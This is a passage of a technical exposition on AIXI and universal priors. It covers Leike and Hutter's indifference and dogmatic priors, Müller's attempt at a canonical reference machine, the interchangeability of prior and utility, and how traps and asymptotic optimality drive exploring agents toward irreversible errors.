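The symbol $\oplus$ means that a 1 in the prefix flips the agent's action at that step and a 0 leaves it unchanged. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 0. On $U'$, this environment has two equally long versions for each step, one that rewards action 1 and one that rewards action 0. Either action therefore has an expected reward of 1/2. The agent can work out the first bit of the prefix from the first reward, but this doesn't help at the second step, which has its own bit.

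The proof generalizes this. For any sequence of actions the agent might take, and any sequence that might reach the underlying program, exactly one prefix converts the first into the second. All prefixes have the same length, so they have the same weight. The probabilities of the first $m$ percepts are therefore the same whatever the agent does. Every policy is then optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how its designer tells it to break ties. If there are more than two actions, the prefix shifts them around a cycle instead of flipping them.

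This machine is easy to criticize because it has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer and its designer has to know the agent's lifetime in advance. If the agent lives longer than $m$ steps, its later actions reach the program unchanged, and the theorem no longer applies.

### The dogmatic prior

The second construction also works for an infinite lifetime. Leike and Hutter choose any computable policy $\pi$ and build an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. After the first deviation, the reward is 0 forever, a condition they call hell. They call the resulting prior dogmatic because AIXI conforms to $\pi$ as if to an ideology in order to avoid hell. The policy has to be computable because the environment must check each action against it.

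*Bad Universal Priors* gives weights of 1/2 and $\varepsilon/2$ to the hell environment and the ordinary mixture. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, has a tidier proof with weights that add up to 1. It pairs every environment with a hell version of itself and moves most of the weight to the hell versions. With $\rho$ for the mixture of the hell versions, the new prior is

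$$\xi' = \varepsilon\,\xi + (1-\varepsilon)\,\rho$$

While the agent follows $\pi$, $\xi$ and $\rho$ give every percept the same probability. An update multiplies both weights by the same number, so their shares stay at $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$ however long the agent runs. Let $V$ be the value that the ordinary mixture expects from continuing with $\pi$ after the history so far. The hell versions expect the same value, so following $\pi$ is worth $V$ under the new prior. Deviating is worth nothing under $\rho$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, which makes at most

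$$\varepsilon \cdot 1 + (1-\varepsilon)\cdot 0 = \varepsilon$$

Whenever $V$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, the action prescribed by $\pi$ is the only optimal one.

The new prior still dominates every hypothesis, because it gives each at least $\varepsilon$ times its former weight. A machine can implement it with a short switch at the start of each program. For $\varepsilon = 1/128$, seven zeros could mean "run the rest as usual", and any other seven bits could mean "run the rest, but give reward 0 once the agent deviates from $\pi$". In sequence prediction, an extra seven bits raise the bound on total squared error by only about 2.4, but here they can determine everything an agent does.

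In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and $\pi$ gets every third bit right. The dogmatic AIXI then earns an average of 1/3 per bit, less than it would by tossing a coin. In another example, it faces several slot machines and can stay forever with any one that has a positive average payout. Leike and Hutter also note that AIXI does succeed at sequence prediction if it cares only about the next reward.

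The construction also needs hypotheses in which a mistake is permanent. If the class contained only fully observable environments where the agent can always get from any state to any other, it would not include a hell. Hutter had proved that in such environments a Bayes-optimal agent whose planning horizon keeps growing eventually acts optimally. The Solomonoff prior covers every computable environment, so it must give some weight to hell.

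### Wei Dai's version

Wei Dai gave an example in the same form as the proof in Leike's thesis. A designer wants to build an agent that qualifies as an AIXI but keeps printing "I am stupid". The designer gives weight $\varepsilon$ to a standard universal prior and the remaining $1-\varepsilon$ to a world where observations and rewards follow the standard prior as long as the agent prints that sentence. After any other output, the reward in that world is 0 forever.

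Let $\varepsilon$ be 0.01, and suppose that the agent expects an average reward of 0.02 from printing the sentence. Under the standard prior alone, the best alternative has an expected reward of 0.9. The agent values that alternative at only 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, so it keeps printing the sentence even though the alternative might earn it 45 times as much. A single positive reward after any other output would refute the hell world, where every reward after such an output is zero, but the agent never tries another output.

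The agent can still disobey if obedience earns too little reward. If people give it a reward of 0 every time it prints the sentence, the ordinary hypotheses increasingly predict that this will continue, and the expected average reward for obeying falls. Once that average is below 0.009, the agent prefers the small chance of a reward of 0.9. The agent is therefore certain to obey while the expected average reward for obeying exceeds $\varepsilon$, and it can keep obeying somewhat longer if the alternatives are mediocre.

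Dai noted that a very small $\varepsilon$ may make the agent impossible to punish, because stray events such as cosmic rays could occasionally cause a reward. With $\varepsilon = 2^{-20}$, which adds 20 bits to the program's length, the agent stays obedient even if it expects an average of only one stray reward of 1 per million steps.

Leike and Hutter use the same freedom to prove that AIXI can imitate any computable policy as closely as one likes. They choose $k$ large enough that discounting makes all rewards after step $k$ negligible. After any history, some hypotheses still predict a positive reward for following $\pi$, so $V$ is above zero. There are only finitely many histories of up to $k$ steps, so some positive number lies below $V$ for all of them. With $\varepsilon$ set to that number, the agent follows $\pi$ for $k$ steps whatever happens, and its value in every environment is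 negligibly different from that of $\pi$. If the agent's lifetime is finite, the policy doesn't have to be computable, since a finite table can list all its actions.

### AIXI's score on another machine

AIXI is guaranteed the highest score only when the score uses the same reference machine as AIXI. Leike and Hutter ask how low AIXI can score on a different one. Every policy scores strictly between 0 and 1, because the measure gives some weight to a computable environment where the reward is always 1 and to another where it is always 0. The lowest-scoring agent makes the same calculation as AIXI but minimizes expected reward.

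That minimizer is uncomputable, but a table of its first $k$ actions is a computable policy. If the rewards after step $k$ carry little enough weight, the table scores within $\varepsilon/2$ of the minimum. A dogmatic prior can then make AIXI imitate the table so closely that their scores differ by less than another $\varepsilon/2$. So for any $\varepsilon$, some AIXI scores within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible score on the original machine, although it has the highest possible score on its own machine.

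We can also keep AIXI fixed and change the machine used to score it. Let $a$ be AIXI's first action. Define an environment that gives reward 0 forever if the first action is $a$ and 1 forever otherwise, and give this environment 99.9% of the weight. The other 0.1% goes to the ordinary mixture, so every hypothesis keeps some weight. Any policy that always starts with $a$, including AIXI, now scores at most 0.001, and any policy that never starts with $a$ scores at least 0.999, so no deterministic policy scores in between.

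The dogmatic construction can also raise scores. For any computable policy, there is a reference machine under which it scores within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum. Leike and Hutter observe that this includes the policy of doing nothing.

Legg and Veness had expected AIXI to score highly on any machine if it could first practise on sample environments. Practice would help against a rigged scoring machine, because nearly all the samples would punish action $a$, so AIXI would soon try another. But practice may not help an AIXI with a dogmatic prior, which can go through the sample environments without ever deviating from $\pi$, as long as it expects $\pi$ to keep yielding more than $\varepsilon$.

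### Why Pareto optimality excludes no policy

Pareto optimality also fails to distinguish AIXI from other policies, though it had seemed to do so regardless of the weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI meets this definition, and Leike and Hutter later proved that every other policy does too.

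Suppose some policy $\tilde\pi$ did at least as well as $\pi$ everywhere and better somewhere. Then the two policies must choose different actions after some history. Leike and Hutter construct a "buddy environment" for $\pi$, which reproduces the percepts of that history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the next action is the one $\pi$ takes, and 0 forever otherwise. In this environment $\pi$ does better than $\tilde\pi$, which contradicts the assumption.

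The buddy environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not, since its program only needs to contain one finite history and one action. It also has finitely many states, so the criterion fails even if the class is restricted to quite simple environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* extends the result to policies that choose actions at random. It uses a history after which $\pi$ is more likely than $\tilde\pi$ to take some action, and the buddy environment rewards that action.

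Weighting the environments would break the tie between these policies, but the weights come from the reference machine. Hutter once wrote, "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal." According to the thesis, its results seriously challenge this claim, and AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence until someone finds a new argument for its optimality. A separate result shows that AIXI also fails to become optimal in the long run in some environments. In 2025, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* cited the dogmatic prior as a notable example of how a bad universal prior can hurt AIXI's performance.

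### Choosing a natural or simple machine

An obvious reply is that nobody would choose such a machine. The dogmatic and indifference priors come from machines designed to cause problems, and an ordinary programming language has no built-in rule about hell.

A reasonable argument supports this. In an ordinary language, the hell version of an environment needs extra instructions to check the agent's actions and stop the rewards. If these take 50 bits, the hell version has about $2^{-50}$ of the original's weight. A version that pays 1 forever after the same deviation takes about as many bits, since only one number in the program changes. The threats and promises attached to any deviation should then be small and roughly balanced. But this is an expectation about typical languages, and the balance can also change with the machine. Leike and Hutter's theorems show that a guarantee for AIXI would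 need a further assumption about the machine, and they hope their bad examples will help others find one.

The earlier test counts a machine as natural if some standard machine can run a short interpreter for it. A stricter test also requires a short interpreter for the standard machine that runs on the machine being tested. Leike and Hutter calculated upper bounds on the lengths of these interpreters for their constructions, and the thesis adds a third. The constants in the last column include the length of a description of the standard machine.

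| Prior | Bits to run the standard machine on the bad one | Bits to run the bad machine on the standard one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indifference | $m$ | $K(m)$ plus a constant |
| Dogmatic | $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, rounded up | $K(\pi) + K(\varepsilon)$ plus a constant |
| Gödel | 0 | $K$ of the axioms of arithmetic, plus a constant |

The requirement excludes the indifference prior if the lifetime is long, because a lifetime of a million steps needs a million-bit prefix. It is much less effective at excluding a dogmatic prior with a simple policy. For "always do nothing" and $\varepsilon = 1/128$, one interpreter takes seven bits, and the other takes little more than the constant. A stricter limit on length would exclude more priors, but someone would still have to choose the limit and the standard machine.

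The Gödel prior in the last row affects only AIXI*tl*, Hutter's computable substitute for AIXI. AIXI*tl* runs a program only if it has found a proof that the program never overestimates its own value. On the Gödel machine, each run begins with a limited search for a contradiction in arithmetic. If the search found one, the machine would report a value of 2, above the maximum of 1. Assuming arithmetic is consistent, this never happens, and the machine gives the same outputs as the standard one. But Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. AIXI*tl* therefore cannot prove that any program will avoid the false report, so it runs none, however much time it has. The two machines compute the same function but lead to completely different behaviour, so comparing interpreters cannot detect the problem.

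Legg and Veness had to choose a reference machine to build their test. They wrote that no canonical universal machine exists and that the choice can significantly affect the results. They thought any complex machine used for testing should resemble the structure of the real world, but they used a very simple one because a realistic machine would be far harder to develop. That is a sensible way to start a series of experiments, but the fact that a machine is easier to build is no evidence that the resulting weights are right.

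Rathmanner and Hutter suggest reducing the effect of the choice of machine by putting prior knowledge before the data. If all of science comes first, the combined sequence is long even when the new data is short, so the predicted continuation hardly depends on the machine. This works less well for an agent. An encyclopedia may describe what happened when other people disobeyed an order, but the dogmatic prior predicts punishment only when this agent deviates from $\pi$. The ordinary and hell hypotheses can therefore fit the encyclopedia equally well.

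### Müller's search for a canonical machine

*Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* includes the questions of what it means that we can't seem to define complexity without a free parameter, and whether complexity is therefore subjective. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller (2010) tried to remove the parameter by averaging over all universal machines. This requires a weight for each machine, and he wanted to derive those weights from the machines themselves.

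His idea was that an unnatural machine should be hard for others to imitate. For example, we can build an odd machine from an ordinary one and a string of a million random bits. The odd machine prints the string when its input is 0, and runs the rest of the input on the ordinary machine when the first bit is 1. It needs only one extra bit of input to imitate the ordinary machine, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate it, because the input must include the whole string.

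Müller turned this asymmetry into a random walk. After a universal machine reads one random bit, it acts as another machine, which treats the remaining input as its program. At least one of the two possible bits leads to a universal machine, and the walk moves only between universal machines. Machines that are easy to imitate should come up often and odd ones rarely. Suppose there are only two machines, and at each step the odd one turns into the ordinary one with probability 1/2, while the ordinary one turns into the odd one with probability one in a million. In the long run, the walk is at the odd machine for only about one step in 500,000. If all universal machines had stable long-run shares like these, the shares could serve as weights.

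They don't. Müller constructs a sequence of universal machines $M_1, M_2, M_3, \ldots$ in which $M_i$ reads $i$ bits. If all of them are 0, it becomes an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it becomes $M_{i+1}$. The chance of moving along the sequence is 1/2 at the first machine, 3/4 at the second and 7/8 at the third. The chance of never leaving it is the product of all these numbers:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty} \bigl(1 - 2^{-i}\bigr) \approx 0.289$$

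From $M_1$, the walk thus has at least a 29% chance of moving on to ever newer machines and never coming back, so the long-run share of every machine is zero. Müller compares the sequence to a computer virus because each machine mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

Some smaller sets of machines do have stable shares, and Müller gives an infinite example. But the choice of set is also arbitrary, as he shows by renaming the outputs. A computable rule can exchange strings with one another, for example by swapping 0101 with a particular string of a million random bits. If every machine in a set with stable shares applies this rule to its output, the new set also has stable shares, and the random string has the probability that 0101 had before.

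Müller thinks that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will run into this difficulty. A physicist who describes a box of gas as a string may list the positions of the particles first or their velocities first, and nothing in the gas determines which description is correct. Choosing the simpler description requires a measure of simplicity, and therefore a machine. Müller's theorem covers the random walk and its variants, while his wider conclusion depends on the argument about renaming. Kosoy encountered the same ambiguity when she had to choose a code between bit sequences and histories of the Game of Life.

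### Trading the prior against the utility function

If no machine is canonical, one can accept that the prior is as subjective as the utility function. Kosoy took this view in reply to Dai, who had concluded from his example that a universal prior isn't good enough for making decisions and that we need to find the right prior. Kosoy answered that no single correct prior exists, and that prior and utility are partly interchangeable.

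To see why, let $P(x)$ be the weight of world $x$ and $U(x,\pi)$ the utility that policy $\pi$ achieves there. Choose any positive number $c(x)$ for each world, multiply the weight by it, and divide the utility by it:

$$P'(x) = \frac{c(x)\,P(x)}{Z}, \qquad U'(x,\pi) = \frac{U(x,\pi)}{c(x)}$$

Here $Z$ is the sum of $c(x)P(x)$ over all worlds, which we assume is finite, and it rescales the new weights to add up to 1. In the expected utility, $c(x)$ cancels:

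$$\sum_x P'(x)\,U'(x,\pi) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_x P(x)\,U(x,\pi)$$

Every policy's score changes by the same factor $1/Z$, so the ranking is unchanged.

This gives two equivalent ways to describe the choice Dai's agent makes. In the first, the agent is 99% sure it is in the hell world and values reward equally in both worlds. In the second, it considers the worlds equally likely and multiplies utilities by 1.98 in the hell world and by 0.02 in the ordinary one.

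| | Weight | Utility of obeying | Utility of deviating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **First description** | | | |
| Hell world | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Ordinary world | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.9 |
| Expected utility | | 0.02 | 0.009 |
| **Second description** | | | |
| Hell world | 0.5 | 0.0396 | 0 |
| Ordinary world | 0.5 | 0.0004 | 0.018 |
| Expected utility | | 0.02 | 0.009 |

We can describe the agent as nearly certain of hell, or as giving hell an even chance and caring 99 times as much about what happens there. It obeys under both descriptions, so we can't tell from its choices which one applies. The descriptions still match the same choices after new evidence, because updating multiplies a world's weight by the same number in both.

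This makes it harder to call the dogmatic agent's behaviour a factual mistake, but it gives a designer no reason to accept that behaviour. Because AIXI's rewards are fixed to run from 0 to 1 in every environment, the designer can't adjust the utilities, and the choice of machine also determines how much each environment matters. A designer who wants the agent to serve particular goals has to choose the prior as carefully as the goals. Dai suggested that even if no prior is correct for everyone, there may be one that is right for a given person, which we could somehow extract and build into an AI. Kosoy thought this was closer to being right but still wanted an initial learning phase, in which an operator might force the agent to try various actions.

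Dai objected that the right amount of exploration depends on the prior. Suppose two theories of physics fit every observation so far equally well, and someone proposes an experiment that would distinguish them but would destroy the universe if the first theory is true. Past data can't settle whether to run it, so the decision depends on how much weight the prior gives the first theory and how much the knowledge is worth if the second is true.

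## How ignorance leads to errors that cannot be undone

In Dai's hypothetical experiment, we would learn which theory is true only after taking the risk. An agent faces the same difficulty whenever it can learn what an action does only by taking it and cannot undo it afterward.

### What counts as a trap

An agent that wastes a step never gets that step's reward back, but it may do as well as ever from then on, so losing some reward is not enough to make a trap. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, therefore judge an agent by its long-run average reward per step, which no finite loss can change. They call an environment recoverable if an agent can still reach the best long-run average after any finite sequence of actions.

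The same idea picks out the actions that do lasting damage. Let $A_\nu(h)$ be the highest expected long-run average that any policy can still reach in environment $\nu$ after history $h$. The action $a$ leads into a trap if

$$A_\nu(ha) < \max_{a'} A_\nu(ha')$$

In words, some other action would have made possible a better future than any policy can now reach. Both sides start from the same history, so bad luck that the agent couldn't have avoided doesn't count.

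An agent can enter a trap knowingly. Suppose one option gives a reward of 1 for ten steps and nothing afterwards, while another gives 0.5 forever. If each reward counts for 10% less than the one before, the weighted average reward is about 0.65 for the first option and 0.5 for the second, so the agent takes the first. It is impatient, but not mistaken about the world. The harder problem is an agent that enters a trap because it doesn't know what its action does.

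Ryabko and Hutter trace the difficulty of learning by acting to traps. A sequence predictor faces no traps, because its guesses don't affect the sequence and it can start guessing well at any time. But removing the traps doesn't make every set of environments learnable, since recovery can take too long. In one of their examples, action $a$ always gives a reward of 1. Action $b$ gives nothing, except that in some environments it gives 2 once the agent has taken it more times in a row than it has taken $a$ in total. After 1,000 steps of $a$, the agent has to take $b$ 1,001 times in a row to test for the higher reward, and if $b$ never gives it, the agent's average reward falls to about 1/2. A failed test doesn't rule out the higher reward, because in other environments it becomes available only after some larger number of $a$'s. Ryabko and Hutter prove that no policy reaches the best average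 reward in all these environments, although none of them contains a trap.

They therefore require fast recovery, meaning that after $k$ bad steps the agent must be able to catch up with a loss that becomes negligible compared with $k$ as $k$ grows. For any countable set of such environments, they construct a policy that reaches the best average reward in each. The policy acts on one hypothesis, occasionally tries to get the higher reward that another hypothesis predicts, and drops whichever one the results contradict.

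A more modest target proposed for environments with traps is the average reward that the agent can still attain after the worst possible start. If the agent can reach a hell where the reward is 0 forever, this target is 0, and every policy meets it.

### Two environments that no policy can handle

Two environments are enough to show why no policy can be good everywhere. In the first, action $\alpha$ gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes it at step 1, and action $\beta$ gives 0 forever. The second is the mirror image, in which $\beta$ gives 1 forever and $\alpha$ gives 0. Later actions have no effect in either. Let $p$ be the probability that a policy $\pi$ starts with $\alpha$. Its values are

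$$V^\pi_1 = p, \qquad V^\pi_2 = 1-p$$

A policy's expected rewards in the two environments add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or less. A policy that makes no random choices gets the full reward in one environment and none in the other.

Regret measures the same loss as the total reward the best policy for the actual environment would have collected, minus what the agent collected. After $m$ steps, the expected regret is $(1-p)m$ in the first environment and $pm$ in the second, so it is at least $m/2$ in one of them. A class of environments counts as learnable only if a single policy can keep regret growing more slowly than $m$ in all of them. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) note in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that traps make this impossible for general environments.

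The agent learns from the first reward which environment it is in, but by then it has already made the only choice that matters. Neither faster learning nor more computing power would help. An agent can prefer $\alpha$ to $\beta$ only if it gives the two environments different weights before it has seen anything.

### One bit of program length

The next example adds a safe alternative, a default action that gives a reward of 0.5 per step. The agent can also press a button, but only once. Under one hypothesis, pressing it gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and under the other, it ends all reward. The agent gets no evidence about the button before pressing it.

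If the two programs are equally long, the hypotheses have equal weight. Pressing is worth 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2, the same as the default, so the agent is indifferent. If the "ends all reward" program is one bit longer, the odds are 2 to 1 that the button gives reward. Pressing is now worth 2/3, so the agent presses, even though it assigns a probability of 1/3 to the button ending all reward. It has no reason to wait, because the default gives the same reward under both hypotheses and waiting would leave the odds at 2 to 1.

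A predictor would soon collect enough observations to outweigh a one-bit difference. Here, that difference leads the agent to take an irreversible action before observations can outweigh it.

A better default gives less protection than one might expect. The agent presses the button when the chance that it gives the maximum reward exceeds the default reward. With a default of 0.9, the odds must be better than 9 to 1, which requires a four-bit difference in program length. With a default of 0.99, seven bits are enough. Halving the gap between the default and the maximum reward adds about one bit to the required difference, while a change of reference machine can easily shift program lengths by a hundred bits.

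### The value of looking first

Now suppose the agent can find out what the button does before pressing it, and the evidence is free and completely reliable. It presses if the button pays and stays with the default otherwise. At odds of 2 to 1, this is worth

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{5}{6}$$

which is 1/6 more than pressing at once. A Bayes-optimal agent therefore looks first.

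| "Ends all reward" program | Chance that the button pays | Default | Press at once | Look first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One bit longer | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Equally long | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| One bit shorter | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Looking is best in every row, and it also removes the danger. The agent still looks first even if looking takes some time. Suppose it earns the default reward while looking, and each reward counts for 1% less than the one before. At odds of 2 to 1, a look that takes $n$ steps is worthwhile as long as $0.99^n$ is above 1/2, which allows up to 68 steps. If looking would take longer, the agent expects more reward from pressing right away, so it presses without looking.

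Less reliable evidence is worth less. If a test gives the right answer 90% of the time, whichever hypothesis is true, following it is worth about 0.78 and reduces the chance of a fatal press from 1/3 to 1/30. But if the test is right less than two-thirds of the time, the odds favour pressing even after a warning. The agent would then press whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing.

The agent's prior also affects how much it can rely on the evidence. Suppose a lamp beside the button shows red if the button is dangerous and green if it is safe. Under a blank prior, "red means danger" and "green means danger" have programs of about the same length. If their weights are equal, seeing the colour doesn't change the agent's estimate of the danger, although a person would understand the signal. The agent first has to learn what the colours mean, perhaps from other buttons whose effects it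 can undo.

The agent may also fail to look because it doesn't know that the act is irreversible. Suppose the button is equally likely to pay or not, and a reliable look takes ten steps. Again, each reward counts for 1% less than the one before. The agent's choice depends on what it believes about a failed press:

| Belief about a failed press | Press at once | Look for ten steps first |
| --- | --- | --- |
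| It costs one step's reward | 0.748 | 0.726 |
| It ends all reward | 0.5 | 0.726 |

If a failed press loses the agent only one step, pressing the button is the quickest way to find out what it does, and taking ten steps to look first would be wasteful. An agent that wrongly believes it would lose only one step will skip a look that could have saved it. The danger is therefore greatest when the agent can't easily get evidence before an irreversible act, or when it thinks the act is reversible.

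### Asymptotic optimality and why AIXI lacks it

One might hope that an agent would at least end up acting well, even if it makes errors at first. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two versions of this goal. Let $V^*_\nu(h)$ be the highest value that any policy can still get in $\nu$ after history $h$. A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class,

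$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

where $h_{<t}$ is the history that $\pi$ itself has produced before step $t$. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of these differences over time goes to zero. The weak version allows infinitely many serious errors, provided the agent spends a vanishing share of its time on them.

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. Orseau disproved this in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) and extended the result to any prior that the agent fixes at the outset. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the proof's central step is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

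*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or always gives 0. The prior puts a weight of 1/2 on action 1 always giving 0 and spreads the rest over the steps at which its reward could start, with 1/4 on the first. Each reward counts for 10% less than the one before. Trying action 1 once at the start and returning to action 0 if it fails is worth 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0.45 = 0.5875, which is better than the 0.5 from never trying it.

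Suppose the agent tries action 1 again at step 100 and gets nothing. The chance that the action will ever give a reward is now 1/103. Another trial is worth at most 102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455, so the agent should stick with action 0. If action 1 started rewarding the agent at step 1,000, the agent would never find out and would get only half of what it could. This example has no trap, and each trial loses the agent at most one step's reward of 1/2. The agent stops because future rewards count for too little to justify another trial.

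Making an agent explore forever isn't simple either. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments if the discount factors are computable. Suppose "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. A strongly asymptotically optimal policy must eventually stop making long runs of "down", since each one lowers its value by a fixed amount. But in another environment that has given the same rewards so far, a long enough run of "down" makes every later "down" give 1. The policy never makes such a run, so it never finds the higher reward.

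A policy can achieve the weak version for some discount factors, including the usual ones that shrink by a fixed percentage each step. Lattimore and Hutter's policy acts on the first hypothesis in a list that fits the history, but at step $t$ it has a $1/t$ chance of starting a burst of about $\log t$ random actions. On average, it starts about 14 bursts in the first million steps. The bursts become rarer and longer but never stop, so the policy will eventually take any short sequence of actions that could reveal a better option.

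Leike and colleagues use Thompson sampling. The agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that hypothesis until most of the discount weight has passed, and then draws again. They prove that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best attainable value goes to zero in every environment in the class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* recommends adding this kind of exploration to alleviate AIXI's failure to become optimal.

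### What the guarantee costs

The button example shows the drawback of asymptotic optimality. If the button pays, an agent that never presses it gets 0.5 when 1 is available, so an agent that is asymptotically optimal under both hypotheses must eventually press it with probability 1. Until it does, its percepts are the same under both hypotheses, so it behaves the same way under both. It will therefore also press the button with probability 1 if doing so ends all reward.

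This holds however unlikely it is that the button gives a reward. If the program in which it does is ten bits longer than its rival, a Thompson sampler draws that hypothesis with probability 1/1,025 each time. It presses the button after about a thousand draws on average, whereas AIXI would never press it.

After the fatal press, the agent counts as optimal because $V^*_\nu$ is measured from the agent's current situation, where every policy gets 0. Lattimore and Hutter point this out and say it seems unavoidable when mistakes can be permanent. *AIXIjs* concludes that an asymptotically optimal agent must be "sufficiently gung-ho in its exploration that it eventually falls into traps". Leike and Hutter similarly object that BayesExp, an agent that explores whenever it expects to learn enough, has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

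An agent can lose a lot of reward by exploring, even without traps. Leike and colleagues describe a choice among $n+1$ slot machines. The first pays $1-\varepsilon$, one unknown machine pays 1, and the others pay nothing. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, a Bayes-optimal agent stays with the first machine, while a Thompson sampler tries about half the others before it finds the best one. With $n = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the Bayes-optimal agent loses 0.1 over 100 steps and the Thompson sampler loses about 50, but the Thompson sampler has then found the best machine and can keep using it.

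Exploration of this kind does work in recoverable environments. Leike and colleagues use a discounted version of recoverability, which compares an agent that follows the worst policy up to step $t$ and then switches to the best one with an agent that followed the best policy all along. The difference between the two agents' expected future values must go to zero as $t$ grows. Under this condition and mild conditions on the discount factors, a Thompson sampler's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps.

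If the agent always looks about 100 steps ahead, a mistake that takes 50 steps to repair reduces its value by a large fraction, however late it happens. If the agent looks further ahead as it gets older, the same mistake reduces its value by a smaller and smaller fraction. Leike and colleagues therefore recommend discount factors that lengthen the agent's horizon over time.

### Destroyed or incapacitated

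Cohen and colleagues prove that the danger extends far beyond specially designed buttons. In their setting, the environment never restarts, and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every environment whose probabilities are computable. They show that any event $E$, such as the agent's destruction, eventually happens if the agent keeps getting opportunities to cause it. This means there must be a computable policy, a type of situation that a program can recognize, a number of steps $k$ and a probability $\varepsilon > 0$ such that the situation recurs forever, and following the policy for $k$ steps from there causes $E$ with probability greater than $\varepsilon$. If no such combination exists, the event has become inaccessible.

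They also assume that the agent's value in the actual environment never approaches the maximum of 1 (the "No Heaven" assumption). The reward may reach its maximum repeatedly, but not for nearly all of the time the agent cares about. Under these assumptions, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

The proof first shows that an asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying everything. Suppose the agent follows some computable policy for $m$ steps from a recurring situation exactly $n$ times and then never again. Another computable environment behaves exactly like the real one until the agent does this for the $(n+1)$th time, and then gives a reward of 1 forever. Everything the agent has seen fits that environment too, but the agent would never get this reward there, so it isn't asymptotically optimal in that environment. The same argument applies however many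 times the agent has tried the policy, so it must never stop trying it.

The agent keeps trying the policy that might destroy it, among others. If each attempt is fatal with probability at least $\varepsilon$, the chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it is below 1% after 500 attempts. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for weakly optimal agents, but it requires that opportunities for such attempts make up a positive share of all steps. They add that the existing asymptotically optimal agents "try everything" even without the No Heaven assumption.

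One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out whether it could fly.

Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" when its destruction has become inaccessible, reasoning that an advanced agent that can no longer find any way to destroy itself must have lost much of its freedom to act. But their definition would also fit an agent that keeps improving its defences, so that the chance of any dangerous act killing it eventually falls below any fixed $\varepsilon$. Such an agent might be safe and capable, and the theorem doesn't rule it out. The theorem also gives no bound on how long destruction takes, so an agent could do useful work for a very long time first.

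The argument depends mainly on the assumption that the agent can't exclude any computable environment. An agent that could rule out the hypothesis "the next jump leads to heaven" would have no need to jump, but a blank prior gives it no reason to rule this out. Cohen and colleagues respond with an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, so it no longer needs to test every danger itself.

### Three different failures

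An agent can lose most of its reward by exploring into a trap, damaging itself or being too cautious, but these errors have different causes. An agent that explores into a trap lacks knowledge of its surroundings. It presses the button because it gives the wrong hypothesis too much weight, or because it has to test every hypothesis eventually. Evidence about the button would help if the agent got it in time.

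An agent may know its surroundings perfectly and still damage itself when it modifies itself. Like the robot that opens its casing, it wrongly assumes that its present program will also make its later choices, and more evidence about buttons wouldn't correct this. The agent makes the same mistake when it calculates the value of looking first, because it assumes it will still be able to use what it finds.

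An agent can also err by being too cautious. If the "pays" program is one bit longer, the agent values a press at 1/3 and keeps to the default forever. If that program is correct, the agent loses 0.5 per step, as much as it would lose by pressing a fatal button. The dogmatic prior produces the same failure in an extreme form. Evidence can't help after a fatal press, but if someone shows an overly cautious agent after a thousand steps that the button pays, it can still press the button and collect 1 per step for the rest of its life.

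Forcing an agent to explore makes it less likely to be too cautious but more likely to enter a trap. It can also make self-modification more dangerous if the agent tries opening its casing.

### Whether a Bayes-optimal agent can make a mistake

A defender of AIXI can object that nothing has gone wrong when it presses the button, because at odds of 2 to 1 pressing has the highest expected value. If 300 agents faced the choice and the button rewarded 200 of them, pressing would earn an average of 2/3, compared with 1/2 for the default. An agent can't be expected to use knowledge it doesn't have. Cohen and colleagues themselves say that it seems reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk isn't worth it.

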